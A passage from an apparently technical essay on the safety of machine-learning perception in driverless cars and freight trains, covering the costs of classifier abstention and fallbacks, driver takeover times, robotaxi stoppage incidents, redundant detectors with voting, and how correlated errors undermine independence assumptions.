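| 5 images | 46 per hour | 10 per hour | 0.1 per hour |
| 20 images | 16 per hour | 11 per hour | 4 per hour |

If abstentions were independent, waiting for three in a row before falling back would reduce the fallbacks to one every 28 hours. But if runs of abstentions last 20 images on average, even a wait of 3 seconds leaves four fallbacks an hour. In those 3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres and a train at 100 km/h travels 83 metres, possibly towards a real obstacle. Requirements therefore have to limit successive abstentions, just as Burton suggests limiting successive errors.

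Abstentions, like misses, probably tend to persist from one image to the next. The same place may also make one car after another abstain. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* describes driverless taxis that repeatedly got stuck over several days in March 2026 while turning right at the same junction. The cause was unknown.

### When a stricter threshold raises the total risk

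A stricter threshold turns some misses into stops, but it also turns correct answers into stops. For N decisions, the total harm is

total harm = N × [remaining error rate × H(error) + (1 − coverage) × H(fallback)],

where H(error) is the average harm from an accepted error and H(fallback) the average harm from a fallback. The ratio H(fallback)/H(error) plays the same role as the penalty ρ in Chow's rule.

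Gogulapati's results on CIFAR-10 can show how the two terms trade off. In the table, each of the 10,000 images counts as a separate decision, and the unit of total harm is one accepted error.

| Coverage | Accepted errors | Fallbacks | Total if a fallback does 1% as much harm as an error | Total at 5% | Total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 0 | 708 | 708 | 708 |
| 90% | 281 | 1,000 | 291 | 331 | 481 |
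| 80% | 98 | 2,000 | 118 | 198 | 498 |
| 70% | 43 | 3,000 | 73 | 193 | 643 |
| 50% | 8 | 5,000 | 58 | 258 | 1,008 |

If a fallback does 1% as much harm as an error, total harm keeps falling as coverage drops to 50%. If it does 5% as much, total harm in the table is lowest at 70% coverage. If it does 20% as much, the lowest total is at 90% coverage, and a system with 50% coverage does more harm than one that never abstains.

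Total harm can rise as the classifier abstains more often, because each additional fallback removes fewer errors. Lowering coverage from 70% to 50% adds 57 fallbacks for each error removed, so it reduces total harm only if a fallback does less than 1/57 as much harm as an accepted error.

A needless stop by a train on open track may well be that harmless, but a stop in a motorway lane may not be. The formula also treats the harm per fallback as constant, but that harm could grow with the number of fallbacks, because drivers may start to ignore frequent requests and remote staff may fall behind.

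### Handing control to the driver

At automation Level 2, the driver watches the road constantly and can correct most mistakes. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks for help. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that the driver is then only a limited fallback, so safety depends much more on perception.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over. In one large set of results, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean is a poor basis for design because some drivers take far longer. Researchers have suggested giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds, and one study found that the commonly used 7 seconds may be too short for most drivers in real situations.

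At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. To give the driver 10 seconds' warning, the classifier would have to abstain while the obstacle was still 360 metres away and very small in the image. Liang and colleagues note that an early request to take over can also be dangerous, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and decide not to respond.

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers read a text while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary one, and the car signalled the driver to take over with 8 seconds left. Of the 113 drivers, 50 (44%) had a collision, mostly with a faster car approaching in the next lane. The scenario was deliberately demanding, so this is not a typical failure rate.

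A car covers 244 metres in 8 seconds at that speed, but needs only about 156 metres to stop if it brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. It could therefore have stopped before the obstacle without the driver's help, although this would have left it stationary in a lane of a fast road. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot before changing lanes.

In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request for the driver to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

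Takeovers on real roads also show that the danger doesn't end when the driver takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 cases in which a car with driver assistance was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

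Drivers often intervene when a gap is already shrinking, so this does not prove that the handover made things worse. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many had begun to brake or steer before the assistance switched off. A driver who has been reading would probably respond later.

### Braking without cause

A car can also brake by itself when its classifier abstains, which puts the vehicle behind at risk. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if

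time gap ≥ driver's reaction time.

A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front if it brakes hard to a stop, however good the brakes are. Gentle braking leaves more room, because the driver behind can brake harder than the car in front.

Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many were caused by unnecessary braking, since a car can also be hit from behind while waiting at a red light. The evidence against Cruise, a driverless taxi company that has since shut down, is more specific. American regulators opened an investigation in 2023 after complaints of inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions,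 and closed it in August 2024 after Cruise recalled its software.

California's rules of April 2026 require companies with a testing permit to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Companies must file a report if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The report must include the type of object that the system identified, which could help to show how often cars brake unnecessarily.

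### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and that slow replies added to the congestion in some cases.

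Waymo does not say what triggered each request, so it is unclear whether a classifier's confidence score was involved. The design is still a form of selective prediction, with a remote worker as the fallback. The requests came at once because one event had put many cars in the same unusual situation.

Such a system can become overloaded suddenly. In a hypothetical example, 70 remote workers support 2,500 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 8,400 requests an hour. If each car makes one request an hour, the workers are busy 30% of the time. If each car makes five, 12,500 requests arrive every hour and the backlog grows by 4,100 an hour. A car that makes a request at the end of the first hour then waits about 29 minutes for an answer.

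Waymo's actual ratio of remote assistants to vehicles is uncertain. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 assistants, in the United States and the Philippines. Waymo declined to give the ratio at a city hearing in March 2026.

According to the official account of that hearing from SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The 1,500 may include some cars more than once, since Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) gives a total fleet of just over 2,500 across five metropolitan areas.

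A delayed ambulance does not count as a crash, so this kind of harm does not appear in Waymo's crash comparisons.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse. He also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

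Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so they can cross junctions "more decisively". This in effect raises coverage, so the cars stop less often, but it is an improvement only if they rarely misjudge a junction without the extra check.

### Other stops in traffic

More than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi was in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The taxis' fallback was to stop where they were, which would have been just as dangerous on that road if a classifier's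 abstention had triggered it, although the cause in this case was apparently not an uncertain classifier.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects similar incidents. During bad weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in the same city and obstructed an ambulance crew. Stopped cars can also run out of charge, as taxis did in holiday traffic in July 2026, blocking the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

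These are individual cases, so they do not show how often a stop causes harm. California's authorities used to learn of immobilised cars only from social media and news reports. Under the new rules, companies must report every stop in a traffic lane that ends with someone retrieving the car or driving it away, in person or remotely. They must also say how long each stop lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. These reports could give a first estimate of H(fallback), although they leave out stops that end when the car drives on by itself.

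Moving off again is also risky. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. European rules allow a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition only after the car or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible causes, from fog to a failed power supply, and find that the rules give operators little guidance on dealing with them. They expect operators to make mistakes, because the job combines long quiet periods with sudden, complex demands. Blasting News mentions one such mistake, in which a remote assistant told a Waymo to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

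### Restricting where and when the system operates

Developers can reply that a well-designed system should rarely need its fallback, because they can keep it out of situations its classifier handles badly. Suppose heavy rain and darkness account for 10% of driving time but 80% of abstentions. Excluding those conditions would reduce abstentions from 360 to 80 an hour and raise coverage from 99% to about 99.8%.

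A restriction can also make the fallback safer. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 works only in traffic jams, where the vehicles behind are moving slowly too. At the system's limit of 60 km/h, a car has less than a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 130 km/h, so hitting a stopped vehicle does less damage.

Restricting when a system operates makes it less useful. BMW's customers, for example, have to drive themselves whenever traffic is flowing freely. Burton expects that many machine learning systems will not have a convincing safety case unless developers restrict the situations the systems cover or accept that the systems will be available less often.

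Waymo's experience in 2026 gives an idea of the commercial cost. California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, and quotes Koopman as saying that airport trips are a "huge fraction" of the value the company could gain. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the ban could make journeys longer and change their price relative to rival services.

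The incidents that led to the ban also show the limits of this approach. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June.

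In these cases, the cars kept driving where they should have stopped or turned away. A map can be used to keep a car off every freeway, but it can't reliably exclude a construction zone that appeared an hour ago. The car has to recognise the zone on its own, and its perception system can also misclassify the zone with high confidence.

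## Combining several detectors to reach the required rate

A confidence threshold does not catch a construction zone that a detector misreads with high confidence, but a second detector may still recognise it. If two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 obstacle in 10,000. Engineers have long built very reliable systems from less reliable parts in this way. For detectors based on machine learning, the difficulty is showing that their misses are independent.

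### Voting rules

When detectors disagree, the vehicle needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. The table compares several rules for detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, assuming errors are independent.

| The vehicle brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
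| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Two-out-of-three voting is the only rule in the table that reduces both missed obstacles and false stops, because one mistaken detector can neither cause a stop nor prevent one. It still misses about 300 times as many obstacles as braking whenever any of the three detectors reports one.

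The three sensors in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* that missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians vote in this way. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are their estimated miss probabilities, the chance that at least two of them miss a pedestrian and the car fails to brake is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1×10⁻⁵.

Each of the first three terms is the chance that both sensors in a particular pair miss. All three terms include the case in which every sensor misses, so the last term subtracts that case twice to leave it counted once.

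Testing the sensors separately takes about a hundredth of the data needed to test the whole system. The estimated failure rate is still 22 times the limit of 5×10⁻⁷ in BMW's blocked-lane example, but it falls with the square of the sample size. If the sensors had missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in about 4,700 encounters, the estimate would meet that limit.

The failure rate could be much higher than this estimate if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to at least two of the sensors, perhaps because of dark clothing on a wet night. The chance of failing to brake then rises to about 1.1×10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate, and a test with 1,000 pedestrians has a 90% chance of including no such person. In a first analysis, Werling and colleagues assume that the sensors fail independently because they are a camera, a lidar and a radar. They examine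 dependence separately and accept that engineers can reduce shared causes of failure but not eliminate them.

### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues took redundancy further in their study of driverless freight trains, where the limit is 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. Their design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses image processing without machine learning. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the two channels in a module do not communicate.

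A module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If both channels see an obstacle but disagree about its distance, the module uses the shorter one. The train continues only if all three modules agree that the track is clear. The study calls this a three-out-of-three system because the train needs three matching results to continue. In BMW's two-out-of-three rule, two is the number of sensors needed to brake.

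The calculation has four steps:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. According to the study, published results suggest that neither kind of channel can yet get below 2%.
2. A module misses an obstacle only if both of its channels do, so its miss probability is 0.04² = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³ = 4.1×10⁻⁹.
4. With two demands a day, the hourly rate is 2/24 × 4.1×10⁻⁹ = 3.4×10⁻¹⁰.

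The result is about 290 times better than the limit, even though each channel is worse than many of the classifiers discussed earlier. For a single module, the paper gives a rate of 6×10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3×10⁻⁴. Either rate would exceed the limit. The error does not affect the final result, which uses the miss probability of 0.0016 directly.

Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors and the voting unit, and found that these mattered far less than classification errors. Their calculation covers only missed obstacles, not false alarms. Any of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised one false alarm an hour, at different times, there would be six needless stops an hour.

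The design is attractive because a few hundred obstacles are enough to check a miss rate of about 4%. Testing the whole system directly against the limit would take 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. This reduction in testing again depends on the channels missing obstacles independently, and all six use cameras.

### How few shared misses break the limit

A common-cause failure is one cause that makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Let β be the share of a module's misses that the other two modules also make for a common reason. The rate of missed obstacles is then approximately

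2/24 × (0.0016 × β + 0.0016³).

The limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system to miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Each module misses 1,600 in a million, so β, the fraction of a module's misses that all three modules share, can be no more than 1.2/1,600, or about 0.075%.

Engineers in other industries use much larger values of β. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) estimates β at 12.3% for hardware and 56.8% for software in a case study of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. These estimates come from scoring features of the design, not from counting failures. The freight train's channels differ more from one another than the reactor system's software channels, which had little diversity, so the software figure is probably too high for the train.

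| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times better |
| 0.075% | 1.0×10⁻⁷ | At the limit |
| 1% | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 13 times too high |
| 12.3% | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 160 times too high |
| 56.8% | 7.6×10⁻⁵ | 760 times too high |

Channels can fail together even if they share no fault, because the same conditions make detection harder for all of them. Suppose that each of the six channels misses 1% of obstacles in clear air and 20% in thin fog, and that 5% of obstacles appear in fog. On average, each channel misses 1.95%, less than half the study's figure. Multiplying the six averages gives a chance of 5.5×10⁻¹¹ that all six channels miss an obstacle. But in fog the chance is 0.2⁶, or 6.4×10⁻⁵, so the true overall chance is about 3.2×10⁻⁶. With two demands a day, that is 2.7×10⁻⁷ per hour, which is over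 the limit.

Calculating the risk separately for each condition avoids this error, provided engineers know which conditions matter. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) sets out a way to do this with a model of two redundant perception channels and the conditions that trigger their misses, such as occlusion, small objects and dense traffic.

Gleirscher and colleagues treat bad weather as the one common cause of failure that their two channels cannot avoid. They expect at least one channel to detect it and stop the train, because dense fog makes successive images look identical and featureless, and heavy snow looks like random noise. The channels might not detect thin fog or dusk, because camera images would still look normal even though a dark object would be hard to see in them.

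### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption about conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

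The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared failures occurred because people made similar mistakes. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds its results. All the common faults in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them.

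The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Proponents of the method criticised the study, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

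Recent results with programs written by AI are similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one study in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models made failures less correlated, but the gain in reliability was less than half of what it would have been if the failures were independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so buying detectors from different suppliers may give less protection than it seems to.

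### Shared errors between neural networks

Neural networks have no programmers who misread a specification, but they often learn from similar data and find the same images difficult. The correlation ρ between two networks' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same inputs. If each network has an error rate of p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

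When error rates are small, even a small correlation makes the second term larger than the first. With p = 4%, two independent networks would both be wrong on 0.16% of inputs. A correlation of 0.25 raises this to 1.1%, and a correlation of 0.58 to 2.4%.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured such correlations on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the network's design or its random starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlations, but only to 0.57 to 0.66.

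Training the networks to make different mistakes lowered the correlation further but made them less accurate. On the letters, the most extreme setting brought the correlation below 0.3 and reduced average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different angle worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25. This suggests that using different sensors makes errors more independent than using different networks with the same camera.

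These networks were simple and had error rates of roughly 8% to 34%, so the correlations might not apply to more accurate ones. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested two digit classifiers with lower error rates, 0.42% and 0.49%. If the errors had been independent, both classifiers would have been wrong on about 0.002% of images. But they gave the same wrong answer on 0.21%, about 100 times as often, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.46.

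The two classifiers had the same basic design and training data. Pairing the first with a weaker network that had a different design and misclassified 1.51% of images lowered the shared errors only slightly, to 0.17%. It also raised the share of images on which the two disagreed from 0.46% to 1.52%.

### Shared errors between sensors

Cameras and lidar work on different physical principles, so there is more reason to expect them to fail on different objects. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that pedestrian detection depends more on distance and apparent size with cameras, and more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes with lidar.

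*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which would be the rate at which both detectors miss the same object if their misses were independent.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
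|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Adding a camera to lidar reduces the share of objects missed within 10 metres from 15.6% to 5.2%. The camera therefore still misses a third of the objects that lidar misses at this distance, while the freight train's limit allows it to miss only 0.075% of them.

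The miss rates are too pessimistic for a braking system, because the labels include distant and partly hidden objects and a detection counts only if it overlaps sufficiently with the labelled position. Part of the overall correlation comes from mixing near and far objects, since it is about 0.40 for all objects but 0.16 within 10 metres. On letters and CIFAR-10, Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations above 0.16 in every pair trained without a special penalty for shared errors.

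Radar often provides the third vote, but *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radar on the nuScenes car misses far more objects than lidar, especially small ones, because its beams are wide and its vertical field of view is narrow. Adding radar to a camera still improved detection considerably. Under two-out-of-three voting, however, a small object that radar misses counts as detected only if both the camera and lidar detect it. In the data from Cao and colleagues, 29.1% of objects within 10 metres are missed by at least one of those two sensors. For objects that radar cannot detect, the vote would therefore miss far more than lidar alone.

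The way a car combines its sensors can also create common causes of failure. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well when, for example, the sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. The assumption fails if a software fault delays data from several sensors, or if a calibration error shifts their positions relative to each other while each one appears to work normally.

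*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against feeding all the sensors into a single model of the surroundings, because this provides redundancy without independence. It suggests two separate channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. Mud on a camera lens would then leave the radar and lidar channel unaffected. Separating the channels removes the faults that come from shared processing, but both channels can still miss an object that is small, far away or hidden.

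### Can a test show independence?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for dependence between the two channels in a module. Both channels process the same images, and an explanation method marks the pixels essential to each decision. A chi-squared test, a standard check for a relationship between two variables, compares the two sets of marked pixels. If it shows a dependence, engineers retrain the neural network or change its design. If it does not, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the channels' misses as independent and multiply their probabilities.

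That last step does not follow. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same dark object at dusk, one because its outline is faint and the other because its texture is, so the test could approve a bad pair. It could also reject a good pair, because two good detectors should both rely on pixels from the obstacle, and their essential pixels will therefore tend to overlap even if their rare mistakes are unrelated.

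Finding no significant dependence is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when a tiny amount would push the failure rate above the limit. The proposed test compares only the two channels within a module, but the final result also requires the three modules to be independent of one another. To make them independent, the study relies on different training and different image-processing software, the kind of diversity that failed to make failures independent in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

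A more direct test would count how often the modules miss the same obstacle, which could reveal a large dependence fairly quickly. If the other two modules also missed 10% of the obstacles that each module misses, all three would miss about one obstacle in 6,250, and a test with 19,000 obstacles would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. A single case would be strong evidence against independence, because independent modules would all miss the same obstacle only once in 240 million.

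Showing that the dependence is small enough is much harder. To demonstrate that the modules together miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million, engineers need 2.5 million obstacles without a shared miss, the same number they would need to test the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated more generally that, for two channels, proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. Butler and Finelli had already made the same point about redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

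The saving in test data therefore comes from an assumption that engineers have to support in other ways, for example by analysing what could cause channels to fail together. Such an analysis can make independence more plausible, but it seems unlikely to establish a figure as low as 0.075%.

### What EN 50129 allows

The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a way to make a design fail-safe against random hardware faults, but not against design errors, software errors or the imperfections of a trained network. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and write that the current European railway standards alone are not enough to certify their detector.

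Under a strict reading of the rule, most of the calculated benefit disappears. A single channel that misses 4% of obstacles has a failure rate of 2/24 × 0.04 = 3.3×10⁻³ per hour, about 33,000 times the limit. The study closes this gap only by multiplying the rates of classification errors, which are systematic.

The rule has a sound basis. Running identical networks on two separate computers protects against a broken processor, but both networks make the same mistake when given the same image. Even diverse programs and networks share many errors. However, under the rule, developers get no credit for improvements they can measure, such as the drop from 15.6% to 5.2% when a camera supplements lidar at close range. Letting developers claim the joint miss rate they have measured would be more reasonable than multiplying the separate rates or ignoring the second channel.

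Gleirscher and colleagues suggest using ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, which allows a safety case to include the remaining errors of machine learning. But it sets no numerical limits for the integrity levels. Developers would have to take the limit of 10⁻⁷ from the railway standards and still justify the independence assumption themselves.

### Abstention inside a redundant system

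Selective prediction can serve as a self-check within each channel. In the freight train's design, the voting unit could treat an abstention like a reported obstacle and stop the train. Suppose a threshold turns half of each channel's misses into abstentions, lowering its miss rate from 4% to 2%. If the channels are independent, the chance that all six miss falls by a factor of 2⁶, or 64.

The gain could be much smaller if the channels share some misses. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on separate data, the correlation between errors rose steadily from about 0.25 in the most uncertain group to about 0.99 in the most confident one. The highest values are imprecise because confident groups contain few errors. A plausible reason for the pattern is that two very confident networks usually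 give the same answer, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

A threshold tends to remove the errors that a second network would have been most likely to catch, so engineers cannot multiply the reduction from abstention by the reduction from redundancy. Suppose all three modules share 1% of their misses and make those shared misses with high confidence. The system then misses 1.3×10⁻⁶ obstacles per hour without a threshold and almost the same number with one.

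Abstentions also add up across channels. If each of the six channels independently abstains on 1% of images, at least one abstains on 5.9% of them. The voting unit would have to respond only to abstentions that persist or tolerate one abstaining channel, and tolerating one gives up some of the protection against misses.

Confidence scores can also feed into sensor fusion, the step that combines the detectors' results. The detectors in safe.trAIn were meant to pass on their uncertainty in this way. Fusion can use weak evidence that a vote would discard, but it may also assume independence. Suppose three detectors each put the probability of a clear track at 90%, and a clear and a blocked track were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is

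0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 99.9%.

If three detectors are each 90% confident but are practically copies of each other, their combined confidence should still be 90%. A system that accepts answers above 99% would drive on if it counted the same evidence three times.

A fusion system can use measured reliability as well as the detectors' confidence. Cao and colleagues gave four fusion detectors a map of how often the camera and lidar succeed at different distances, directions and lidar point densities. This raised their average precision by up to 1.3 percentage points. The improvement is modest, but engineers can inspect the map before the car drives, which they cannot easily do with weights inside a network.

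Fusion also needs a rule for missing answers. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for recognising AI-generated images that combines five scores from three detectors. On one deliberately tiny image, four scores were missing because of processing failures, and the fifth gave only a 2% probability that the image was AI-generated. The fusion step returned a probability of 99.85%, because its training had included no missing scores and its default responses to them strongly favoured the wrong answer.

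Three of the missing scores came from the same detector and failed together because they shared a preprocessing step. A quorum rule requiring answers from at least two types of detector would have made the whole system abstain. The abstentions in this experiment came from technical failures, not low confidence, but a vehicle's fusion step would face the same problem if several detectors abstained at once. None of the 2,080 ordinary test images caused an abstention, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the fault.

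A runtime monitor checks a detector during operation and triggers a safe response if something seems wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monitors built into the model from external ones, which examine the model's inputs, internal signals or outputs. External monitors such as PROWL in safe.trAIn can complement a confidence threshold by flagging unfamiliar objects.

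However, a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. An object detector may handle a new type of truck correctly and still miss an ordinary pedestrian. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar data.

The right response also depends on the problem. A backup sensor may help if the camera image is noisy, but not if a familiar object looks unusual, as an overturned truck does. If the object belongs to none of the categories the model was trained on, Ferreira and colleagues advise against a response that relies on a better classification.

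Some monitors can work without classifying objects. For a robot in a factory, a laser can check whether anything is within the braking distance. This check is simple enough to verify thoroughly, and it does not share the classifier's mistakes about what an object is. On a road or railway, the same check could be too cautious to use, because the vehicle might stop for a plastic bag or a signal post beside the track.
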